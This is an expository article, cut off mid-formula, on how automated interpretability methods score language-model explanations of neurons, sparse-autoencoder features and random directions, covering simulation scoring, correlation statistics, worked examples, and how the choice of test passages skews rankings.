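# How automated explanation scores rank neurons, learned features and random directions

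## Neurons, directions and explanation scores

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a part of the network is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words for rivers and lakes". Another model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict how that part behaves on other text, and the explanation is scored on how good the predictions are. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. Their employer, OpenAI, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in three hundred, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

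The loop works on any unit, meaning anything inside a network that gives one number per token (a word or piece of a word). Besides neurons, researchers have scored learned features, which come from an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, and random directions. They use the scores to judge which kind of unit is easiest to interpret, and so which parts of a network are worth studying individually.

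### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. The vector is usually taken from the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Some studies instead use the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output.

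A direction is a set of weights, one for each coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Its activation on a token is the weighted sum of those coordinates, which is the dot product of the weights and the vector. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and their activations on the token "lake" are 3, 3 and 6. The activation vector is then (3, 3, 6), and the direction with weights (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) has activation 2 − 1 + 4 = 5. If the vector on the token "bank" is (0, 6, 0), the same direction has activation −2. A neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0.

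One can make a random direction by drawing each weight from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. In a layer with 512 coordinates, a typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.04, so the direction blends hundreds of neurons and no single neuron dominates it.

### Why neurons mix meanings, and what sparse autoencoders do about it

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the history in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

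Sometimes a layer's neurons don't line up with the properties it represents. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a layer with two neurons that represents two properties of the input along perpendicular directions. If those directions coincide with the neuron axes, each neuron tracks one property. If they are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties and is harder to interpret on its own. The layer has lost no information, and the weights (0.71, 0.71) would still pick out one of the properties cleanly.

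Superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, is a harder case. The properties' directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, and rotating the axes can't fix this because there are fewer axes than properties. With three properties in a plane, the best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, and a reading along any one direction then includes minus one half of each of the other two properties' values. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition helps the network only if each property is rare, since otherwise the interference would cancel the gain.

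Rarity also gives a way in. If only a few properties are present on any token, one can look for a large set of directions such that a handful of them suffices to rebuild each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder does this. It is a network with one hidden layer, wider than its input, that learns to reproduce activation vectors while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, an activation vector x passes through two steps:

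$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, c holds the hidden activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant α times the sum of the hidden activations, and it pushes most of them to zero.

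Each hidden unit is a learned feature. It reads from the direction given by one row of M, and because this version reuses M for the output, it also writes to that direction; other designs learn the two directions separately. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 coordinates, so a hidden layer twice as wide yields 1,024 learned features. Later dictionaries are far larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and in all of the paper's autoencoders fewer than 60 features were active on a token. A learned feature is therefore inactive on almost every token, while a random direction has a positive or negative value on practically every token.

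### Random directions as the comparison

A good explanation score for a neuron means little on its own. Similar texts tend to produce similar activation vectors, so almost any weighted sum of the coordinates will be high on some recognisable cluster of texts, and almost any direction might score equally well. Scoring random directions tests this. If neurons score no better, the coordinate axes are not special, and explaining a layer neuron by neuron is an arbitrary way of dividing it. The same test applies to learned features, since training an autoencoder is wasted effort if random directions are equally explainable.

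There is some reason to expect meaningful directions to line up with individual neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP block, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately and so gives the axes a role in the computation. The residual stream has no such function, and Cunningham and colleagues see little reason for meaningful directions to line up with its axes.

Researchers first debated this question in image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the held-out images that most strongly activated single neurons in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, did the same for random directions, and compared the two sets by eye. Both seemed equally coherent, and they concluded that neurons were no better a basis for inspecting a layer than random directions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*,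 used a count instead. For every neuron, they took the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations, measured how well those regions overlapped with regions that people had labelled with some concept, and counted the distinct concepts that at least one neuron matched. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the count fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotated layer was just as useful for classifying images, since a later layer could undo the rotation exactly. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop after rotation in both of the networks it covers. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons.

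These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests differ in strictness. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the images that activate a unit most strongly have something in common, a test that a great many directions can pass. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether a unit's strong activations across a whole data set coincide with a named concept.

Language data support the suspicion about top examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) argues that single neurons in the language model BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when they in fact encode something far more complex. Shi and colleagues report that, in its experiments, annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a given unit. They found one in 80% of cases for neurons, 82% for random directions, and only 14% for sentences picked at random. One neuron supported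 three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which body of text the sentences came from. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions) and had no confidence intervals, but they show no sign of an advantage for neurons. People find a theme in the top sentences for almost any direction, so a description has to predict something before it counts as an explanation.

The test in *Network Dissection* requires prediction, but only of concepts on a fixed list, so a unit gets no credit for tracking anything else. Free-text explanations remove that restriction, but they require one model to write them and another to apply them.

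### Explaining a unit and scoring the explanation

The methods in use share three steps, which an invented unit can illustrate.

The researcher first runs the network over a large body of text and records the unit's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, but in their 131,000-feature dictionary an average of 30% of the features in a layer activated at most 200 times and 15% never activated, which leaves the explainer nothing to describe. Suppose our unit reaches 8 on "lake" and "river", 6 on "bank" in financial news, and 2 on "swam".

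The explainer then receives selected passages with the active tokens marked or their activations listed. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the five most activating excerpts, each 64 tokens long. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B forty examples of 32 tokens each. They found that examples from the top of the activation range produce concise explanations that miss weaker activations, while examples from the whole range can produce explanations that are too broad. Our explainer receives only top passages, all about water, and writes "words for rivers and lakes".

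Finally, the scorer receives the explanation and passages that the explainer did not see. Depending on the method, it then predicts a number for each token, sorts the passages into active and inactive, or performs some other task. In the first task, for example, the scorer might receive two short passages, "They swam across the lake" and "The bank raised its rates".

| Token | They | swam | across | the | lake | The | bank | raised | its | rates |
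|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorer's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scorer did what the explanation told it to do. It missed the bank, and a score should register that.

### The statistics and their chance levels

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. With a for the true activations, â for the predictions and bars for averages, it is

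$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth score 0 on average. For the ten tokens above, it is 0.76. It would have been 0.97 if the unit had not activated on "bank", so a single unexplained meaning lowers the score by about a fifth. The scorer also predicted 10 where the true value was 8, but this does not lower the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) notes that correlation ignores any positive rescaling of the predictions. Chen also checks the chance level with shuffled explanations, which belong to other units. Over 49 learned features, one scorer averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

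Balanced accuracy applies when the scorer answers yes or no. It is the average of the share of active items that the scorer accepts and the share of silent items that it rejects. Guessing or always answering "no" gives 0.5 whatever the mix of items. Plain accuracy depends on the mix. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each feature on 14 passages, 10 of which are random. If the feature is silent on all the random ones, a scorer that always answers "no" gets a plain accuracy of 0.71. With equal numbers of active and silent items, such as the ten of each in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the two measures are equal.

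AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the scorer rates each passage. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half, so it needs no cutoff for which ratings count as a "yes". Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution p is from another, q, as the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. Paulo and colleagues use it to measure how much altering a unit changes the network's predictions for the next token. If the original network gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered network gives each 0.5, the divergence of the altered predictions from the original ones is 0.51 with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the predictions did not change. KL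 divergence has no upper limit and no chance level, so it is used to measure the size of the alteration's effect rather than to grade an explanation.

Scoring methods can differ in how they rank neurons, learned features and random directions, and in the size of the gaps between them. A gap here is the difference in typical score between two kinds of unit under one method. Two methods could give the same order but different gaps. If one placed neurons barely above random directions and another placed them close to learned features, a researcher choosing what to study would draw opposite conclusions. Raw gaps are also hard to compare across methods, because a gap of 0.1 covers a tenth of the distance from chance to a perfect score for a correlation, but a fifth of it for balanced accuracy. For some of the methods, nobody has reported scores for all three kinds of unit.

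## Simulation scoring: predicting activations token by token

Simulation scoring is the oldest of the scoring methods, and researchers have applied it to neurons, learned features and random directions. The scorer uses the explanation to predict the unit's activation on every token of the test passages. Bills and colleagues call the scorer a simulator because it stands in for the unit. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes a new way of explaining polysemantic neurons, still defines its score this way.

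### From recorded activations to a score

The first step is to find text on which the unit is active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes, report that Bills and colleagues ran the network on 50,000 passages and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 most activating ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who reused the procedure for learned features, took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded the unit's activation on every token. They then rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the explainer receives the same range of numbers for every unit.

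GPT-4 then received five of the top 20 fragments and had to suggest when the unit fires. The original prompt puts each token on its own line, followed by a tab and the token's activation, according to a July 2024 post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that several rewritten prompts all beat the original when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but that the prompts showed no significant difference overall when GPT-4 wrote them.

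The simulator gets the explanation and a new fragment, with the word "unknown" beside every token where the activation would go. It doesn't have to write its predictions out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so at each "unknown" one can read off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10. After rescaling them to add up to 1, the researcher takes their average as the prediction for token t:

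$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

If the simulator gives 10 a probability of 0.8 and 5 a probability of 0.2, its prediction is 9. One pass through the simulator yields the predictions for a whole fragment. But the researcher needs access to the probabilities. OpenAI's public interface supplied them for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations.

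The usual test is a top-and-random set, with five highly activating fragments that the explainer did not see and five random ones. The score is a single Pearson correlation across all 640 tokens, so the simulator has to predict differences between fragments as well as between tokens within a fragment.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a unit's highest activation anywhere is 4.0, its explanation is "words about heavy rain", and the test sentence is "Heavy rain flooded the old town".

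| Token | Heavy | rain | flooded | the | old | town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activation | 0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator's prediction | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled activation minus its mean (2) | −2 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Prediction minus its mean (3) | 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0 | 48 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

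The products add up to 66. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the activations and 72 for the predictions, so the score is

$$r = \frac{66}{\sqrt{80 \times 72}} \approx 0.87$$

The simulator applied the explanation to "Heavy", where the unit does not activate, and predicted too high an activation for "flooded". It still scores well because it correctly placed the peak on "rain", which alone contributes 48 of the 66.

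### What the correlation hides

Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions because it divides by their spread. It also subtracts their mean, so adding 1 to every prediction would leave the score at 0.87, even though the simulator would then be predicting some activity on "the" and "old". Chen proves both points and notes that a step in OpenAI's own code, which calibrates the predictions to the unit's true range, therefore can't change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards. Uneven stretching does affect the score. For example, predictions of 0, 1 and 4 for true values of 0, 1 and 2 score 0.96 instead of 1.

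Because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, it allows a fair comparison between a random direction with small activations and a learned feature with large ones. But it doesn't measure whether a unit's activations are large enough to matter to the network, or whether the simulator can predict when the unit's activation is exactly zero.

A more serious weakness is that explanations that are too broad can still score well. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word stop", the simulator will predict activation on every "stop" and can still get a high correlation. Its errors lower the score only if the test passages contain "stop" in other contexts. They may well not, because the test uses only 640 tokens, half of them from the unit's own top passages.

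*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same argument with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that names both 2000 and 2001. Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, yet it is likely to get a perfect score, because "2001" will seldom appear in ten passages. The paper also tested 300 of OpenAI's top-scoring explanations. Their average precision (the share of the text fitting the explanation on which the neuron was active) was 0.64, and their average recall (the share of the neuron's activity that the explanation covered) was 0.50. A measure combining the two had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. Because all 300 explanations had high scores, there was little variation for a correlation to pick up, so the −0.1 doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative across the whole range. The narrow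 range of scores doesn't explain the low precision and recall, however.

The score also depends on the simulator. Chen gave different simulators the same explanations and passages for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4's published predictions from 2023, 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers. These differences come from the simulators alone, so scores for two kinds of unit are comparable only if the same simulator produced both.

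### Neurons and optimised directions in GPT-2

The early comparisons between kinds of unit date from 2023 and 2024, and the models that wrote and applied the explanations are now several generations old. The absolute scores from these comparisons are of historical interest, but later work has had to confirm or correct how the units ranked and roughly how far apart they scored.

Neurons scored poorly from the start. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, reports an average score of 0.15 across all the neurons, with lower scores in deeper layers. The typical neuron scores below the average. In Chen's sample of 400, GPT-4's mean was 0.160 but its median was only 0.099, so a minority of well-explained neurons raised the mean.

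A low average could have two causes. The neurons might be hard to explain, or the explainer and simulator might be too weak to do better on anything. Bills and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate them. They looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons, starting from random ones and alternating between two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the current direction and simulates its activations from the explanation.
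2. The researchers hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction so that its true activations follow them more closely.

If v is the direction's list of weights and x_t the activation vector on token t, the adjustment raises

$$r(v) = \mathrm{corr}\left(v \cdot x_t, \; \hat{a}_t\right)$$

Since v · x_t changes smoothly with v, the gradient of r gives the way to adjust v to increase r. Adjusting v this way is essentially linear regression, which looks for the weighted sum of many quantities that best tracks a given list of numbers. The explainer then writes a new explanation for the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

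Atkinson and Feucht report that the optimised directions in layer 10 reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718. The layer's neurons averaged 0.147, and about 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.718. Since the same explainer and simulator could do far better on other directions in the layer, the scoring method wasn't the reason the neurons scored low.

However, we can infer very little about typical directions from this result, because the procedure optimises the same score it reports and has many coordinates to adjust. Each cycle moves the direction towards its explanation, and the next explanation starts from the improved direction. Neither step prevents different starting points from ending at the same few easy directions, such as one that tracks a common word. A score of 0.718 shows that highly explainable directions exist, as do the roughly 1.5% of neurons that reach that level without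 optimisation. It doesn't show how common such directions are or how neurons rank against random directions. Finding that out requires scoring random directions without optimising them first.

### Five kinds of direction in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues did this for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, layer by layer. They compared learned features with random directions, the stream's own coordinates, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most. ICA finds directions whose activations are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. The researchers scored 150 units of each kind on top-and-random sets and plotted the means with 95% confidence intervals. For random directions and coordinates, they replaced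 negative activations with zero so that these units, like learned features, had no negative activations.

The dictionary had twice as many features as the residual stream has coordinates. In the early layers, its features scored far above all four alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA matched them by layer 4, and in the final layer the learned features were barely ahead. The order was the same on random passages alone, although all the scores were lower.

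Individual features varied widely. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary, an arbitrary selection, had these explanations and scores:

| Explanation written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with weaker activation on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
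| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The vague second explanation did worse than no explanation. The fourth describes two unrelated things and has the highest score of the five, so a high simulation score doesn't guarantee that a unit has a single meaning.

With so much variation, the sample size limits how small a gap the study could detect. Chen's figures for GPT-4 on GPT-2 XL imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 between neurons. If the units in Pythia-70M varied that much, the average score of 150 units would have a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.03. That is narrow enough to establish the large lead in the early layers, but the study could easily miss small differences between the weaker methods.

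This matters for another of the paper's findings, that the residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. One would expect this result in the residual stream, but it doesn't show how neurons in general compare with random directions. The neurons that OpenAI explained are in the hidden layers of MLP blocks, which the finding doesn't cover.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the MLP layers, with what they call mixed success. Many learned features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated on any text. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features may have been active enough to explain. The protocol skips any unit whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the average for learned features covers only those that activate reasonably often. Random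 directions are hardly ever skipped, because their activations vary on practically all text. The averages therefore compare random directions in general with only the more active features in the dictionary.

The lead may fade in later layers because sparse autoencoders work less well there. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that later features are more complex and are often better described by their effect on the network's output than by the text that activates them. For example, one feature in the last layer raises the probability of a closing parenthesis, but an explainer given only activating passages has to infer this from text inside parentheses. The language models of the time were also poor at recognizing patterns that depend on the previous or next token. If the last two explanations are right, simulation scores understate how interpretable the later features are, and the small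 gap in the last layer reflects the scoring method as much as the units.

ICA's relatively good results suggest that the score favours activations with a long tail of rare, high values. Across dictionaries of several sizes, features with such a tail tended to score somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.2 between skew and score. ICA searches for distributions like this, and an autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours them too. Some of the learned features' advantage might therefore come from being inactive most of the time, which their learned bias and ReLU make possible, rather than from having better directions.

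### Learned features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Pythia-70M is a tiny model, so it was unclear whether learned features would keep their advantage in a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

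They first checked whether the features were just single neurons. For a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, they computed each feature's correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the autoencoder had found something that a search through single neurons would have missed.

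Anthropic's team then scored 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons by simulation, with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and simulator. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The paper plots the two distributions but gives no averages, so the gap can't be compared with the one in Pythia-70M. The scores would be hard to compare in any case, because Anthropic's pipeline, which the team had built for an earlier study of a one-layer model, uses a rank correlation instead of Pearson's and takes half of its test snippets from across the unit's whole activation range.

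A second test dispensed with simulation. Claude 3 Opus read text on which a unit was active and rated how well the unit's description fitted it, using this rubric:

| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
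| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Learned features again did significantly better than neurons, this time neurons from the preceding layer. The rubric measures specificity (whether the concept is present when the unit is active) but not sensitivity (whether the unit is active when the concept is present). A description can therefore get a 3 even if it also fits a lot of text on which the unit is inactive. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to quantify because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way.

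The study supports ranking learned features above MLP neurons in a model far larger than Pythia-70M. Neither test included random directions, so it remains unclear whether those neurons would score higher than random directions, or by how much.

### Cost and repeatability

The main strength of simulation is that the simulator must use the explanation to predict which tokens activate the unit and how strongly, whereas a test on whole passages would only require it to recognise the topic. Bills and colleagues also found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, and that the correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable substitute for a more demanding test that replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones.

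Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. EleutherAI found that simulating five examples took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while the simpler yes-or-no tests it was proposing took fewer than 800 prompt tokens and about 12 output tokens. At July 2024 prices, simulation for a million features would have cost about $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly 38 times as much as the simpler tests.

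Most of that cost came from the long prompt. EleutherAI also had the scorer write out its predictions in a structured format, which made simulation slow. Reading the probabilities directly removes that step. In Chen's 2026 study, Llama 3.1 8B simulated 11,590 passages in 2 hours and 10 minutes on one graphics processor. Chen also projects that Jev could score 100,000 features on 640 tokens each for about $186 using a coarse two-level scale, so price is no longer a good reason to stop at 100 or 150 units of each kind.

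Larger samples would help, because a single unit's score is very unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored about 250 learned features in each of two models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It measured repeatability with a coefficient that is 1 if each feature keeps its score and near 0 if the differences between features don't persist. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the coefficient for simulation was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other. With a new random set of activating examples from the same text, it fell to −0.02 and −0.05. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

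Averages were steadier than individual scores, but they still depended on the source of the text. Across four collections, from general web pages to computer code, the average simulation score of the features in Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. Averaging over enough units can make a comparison between kinds of unit reliable even when individual scores are noisy. But the choice of text alone can shift an average by 0.14, so a gap between the averages for neurons, learned features and random directions is interpretable only if all three come from the same text.

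## How the choice of test passages changes the simulation ranking

Even with the same body of text, simulator and scoring formula, a unit's simulation score depends on which passages are in the test. In one experiment on Pythia-70M, choosing different passages changed the order of the units. In other small models, it changed some score gaps by a factor of five or more.

### Top passages, random passages and mixtures

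Besides the usual top-and-random sets, researchers use top-only sets, which contain just the passages on which the unit is highly active, and random-only sets.

Random passages most closely resemble the ordinary text that an explanation should ideally cover, and Cunningham and colleagues regard them as the proper test when the sample is large. But a random sample of only a few hundred tokens probably contains strong activations for only the most common units. For the other units, the correlation then depends on small fluctuations near zero and understates how well the explanation fits. This probably affects learned features most, because they are active on the fewest tokens.

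Adding top passages guarantees some strong activations. Atkinson and Feucht also argue that it lets researchers test the method as if they had already solved the problem of neurons with several meanings, which may have no simple explanation that fits all their behaviour.

The protocol of Cunningham and colleagues also filters the random passages, keeping one only if the unit's activation varies somewhere in it. This rules out almost no text for a random direction, but nearly all text for a learned feature that responds to rivers. The passages that remain for the feature probably mention something like a river, so the simulator has more trouble telling them from the top passages. The filter should therefore lower the feature's score on a mixed set and leave the random direction's score unchanged.

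### A reversal in the residual stream

The same researchers ran a forerunner to the five-way comparison in Pythia-70M earlier in 2023, using the residual stream at layer 2. They scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind on all three types of test set. The neurons here are the coordinates of the residual stream.

| Test passages | Result |
|---|---|
| Top and random | Neurons clearly beat random directions and equalled learned features |
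| Top only | Learned features beat every other kind |
| Random only | Learned features beat every other kind |

Learned features can lead on both halves of the test and lose that lead on the whole test, because the pooled correlation also reflects the difference between the halves, which the correlation within either half does not.

The researchers picked the passages with the highest average activation as top passages. Some neurons in the residual stream have activations that stay high throughout a passage, for instance in text that consists largely of numbers. If GPT-4 explains such a neuron as responding to numbers and lists, the simulator predicts high values throughout the numerical passages and low values elsewhere. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is then high across all ten passages but low or zero within any one of them, because the explanation doesn't indicate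 which tokens have the higher values.

In an MLP layer of the same model, learned features beat both neurons and random directions, so the anomaly may be specific to the residual stream. It was also absent from the later paper, where learned features scored highest on mixed sets in the early layers and the stream's neurons did no better than random directions. By then the researchers had changed how they trained the dictionaries and had begun replacing the negative activations of neurons and random directions with zero. This removes the difference between passages where a neuron is mildly negative and passages where it is strongly negative, which could have lowered the neurons' scores on mixed sets. No experiment has tested the two changes separately. The reversal comes from one layer of one small model, but the arithmetic behind it applies to every pooled correlation.

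### Splitting the correlation

Chen writes that arithmetic out. Let a_st be the true activation on token t of passage s, m_s the average over that passage, which has n_s tokens, and m the average over all tokens. With B for the variation between passages and W for the variation within them, the share of the total variance that lies between passages is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{B}{B + W}, \qquad B = \sum_s n_s (m_s - m)^2, \qquad W = \sum_s \sum_t (a_{st} - m_s)^2$$

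If η is 1, the unit is constant within every passage. If η is 0, all passages have the same average. Let η̂ be the same quantity for the simulator's predictions. Two further correlations complete the split. The within-passage correlation r_w compares activations and predictions after each has had its own passage average subtracted, and the between-passage correlation r_b compares the passage averages, weighted by length. The simulation score is then

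$$r = \eta\,\hat{\eta}\,r_b \; + \; r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

The formula follows from writing each list of numbers as the sum of its passage averages and the deviations from them. The deviations add up to zero within every passage, so they are uncorrelated with anything that is constant within passages. The cross terms are therefore zero, which leaves only the two products in the formula.

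If a simulator makes a flat guess, predicting the same number for every token in a passage, then η̂ is 1, the second term disappears and the score is η r_b. The best flat guess is the true average of each passage, which scores η. So η is the highest score available to an explanation that identifies the right passages but gives no information about the tokens within them.

Two invented units show how much this can matter. Each has one top passage and one random passage, both four tokens long.

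| | Sustained unit | Spiking unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the top passage | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 9, 0, 0, 0 |
| Activations in the random passage | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Passage averages | 8.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 and 0 |
| Variation between passages (sum of squares) | 128 | 10.125 |
| Total variation (sum of squares) | 130 | 70.875 |
| Score of the best flat guess (η) | 0.992 | 0.378 |

A flat guess is almost perfect for the sustained unit, where √(128/130) is 0.992. It scores much lower on the spiking unit, where √(10.125/70.875) is 0.378, because most of that unit's variation is between one token and its neighbours.

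A simulator with the opposite abilities gets the pattern within a passage right but can't distinguish between the passages. For the sustained unit, it predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 in both passages and scores 0.124. For the spiking unit, it predicts 9, 0, 0, 0 in both and scores 0.655, even though it wrongly predicts a spike in the random passage.

Suppose the sustained unit's explanation fits only the topic and the spiking unit's explanation fits only the token. On the mixed set, the sustained unit scores 0.992 and the spiking unit 0.655. On the top passage alone, the prediction for the sustained unit doesn't vary, so it scores zero, while the prediction for the spiking unit is perfect. The ranking reverses, much as it did in Pythia-70M, where learned features were more like the spiking unit and some residual stream neurons were more like the sustained one.

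In the residual stream, the activations of random directions may depend on a passage's topic. Chen measured η for neurons and learned features but not for random directions, so we don't know how much of the published scores for random directions comes from telling passages apart.

### How far a flat guess gets on GPT-2 XL neurons

Chen applied the split to OpenAI's published data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. These test sets are top-and-random, and the files list each neuron's five top passages first. A very crude rule can therefore predict 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest.

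| Source of the predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| True average of each passage | 0.288 |
| 1 for the first five passages, 0 for the rest | 0.227 |
| Jev, reading GPT-4's explanations | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's simulator, reading the same explanations | 0.160 |
| Jev, reading shuffled explanations | 0.017 |

The passage averages are an oracle, since computing them requires the true activations. The first-five rule needs only the order of the file, and it beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score, but the lead is too large for that to explain.

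GPT-4's simulator was never given the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used it. Its predictions did carry information about individual tokens, with an average within-passage correlation of 0.143. Putting the averages into the formula splits GPT-4's score of 0.160 into roughly 0.13 from within passages and 0.02 from between them. The parts don't quite add up because an average of products differs from a product of averages. This split can't be worked out from the pooled score alone, because a simulator that recognised the right passages but not the right tokens within them could also have scored 0.160 or more.

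The gap between the two simulators divides quite differently. Jev led GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages. When Chen instead used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the activations, the lead disappeared (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4). A gap between neurons and random directions could also come mostly from differences between passages, and readers can't check this if a study reports only pooled correlations. Reporting r_w beside the pooled score would let them check, and it requires no new predictions.

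### Where the passage begins and ends

The within-passage correlation also has a weakness, which depends on how the passages are cut. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of learned features, stores 17-token snippets for many features in GPT-2 small and centres each active snippet on the token with the strongest activation. Chen used these snippets for simulation and tried a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others. The rule's average score was 0.732 over 500 randomly chosen features.

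One can work out why it does so well. If the unit is silent on every token except the middle one, the rule scores

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

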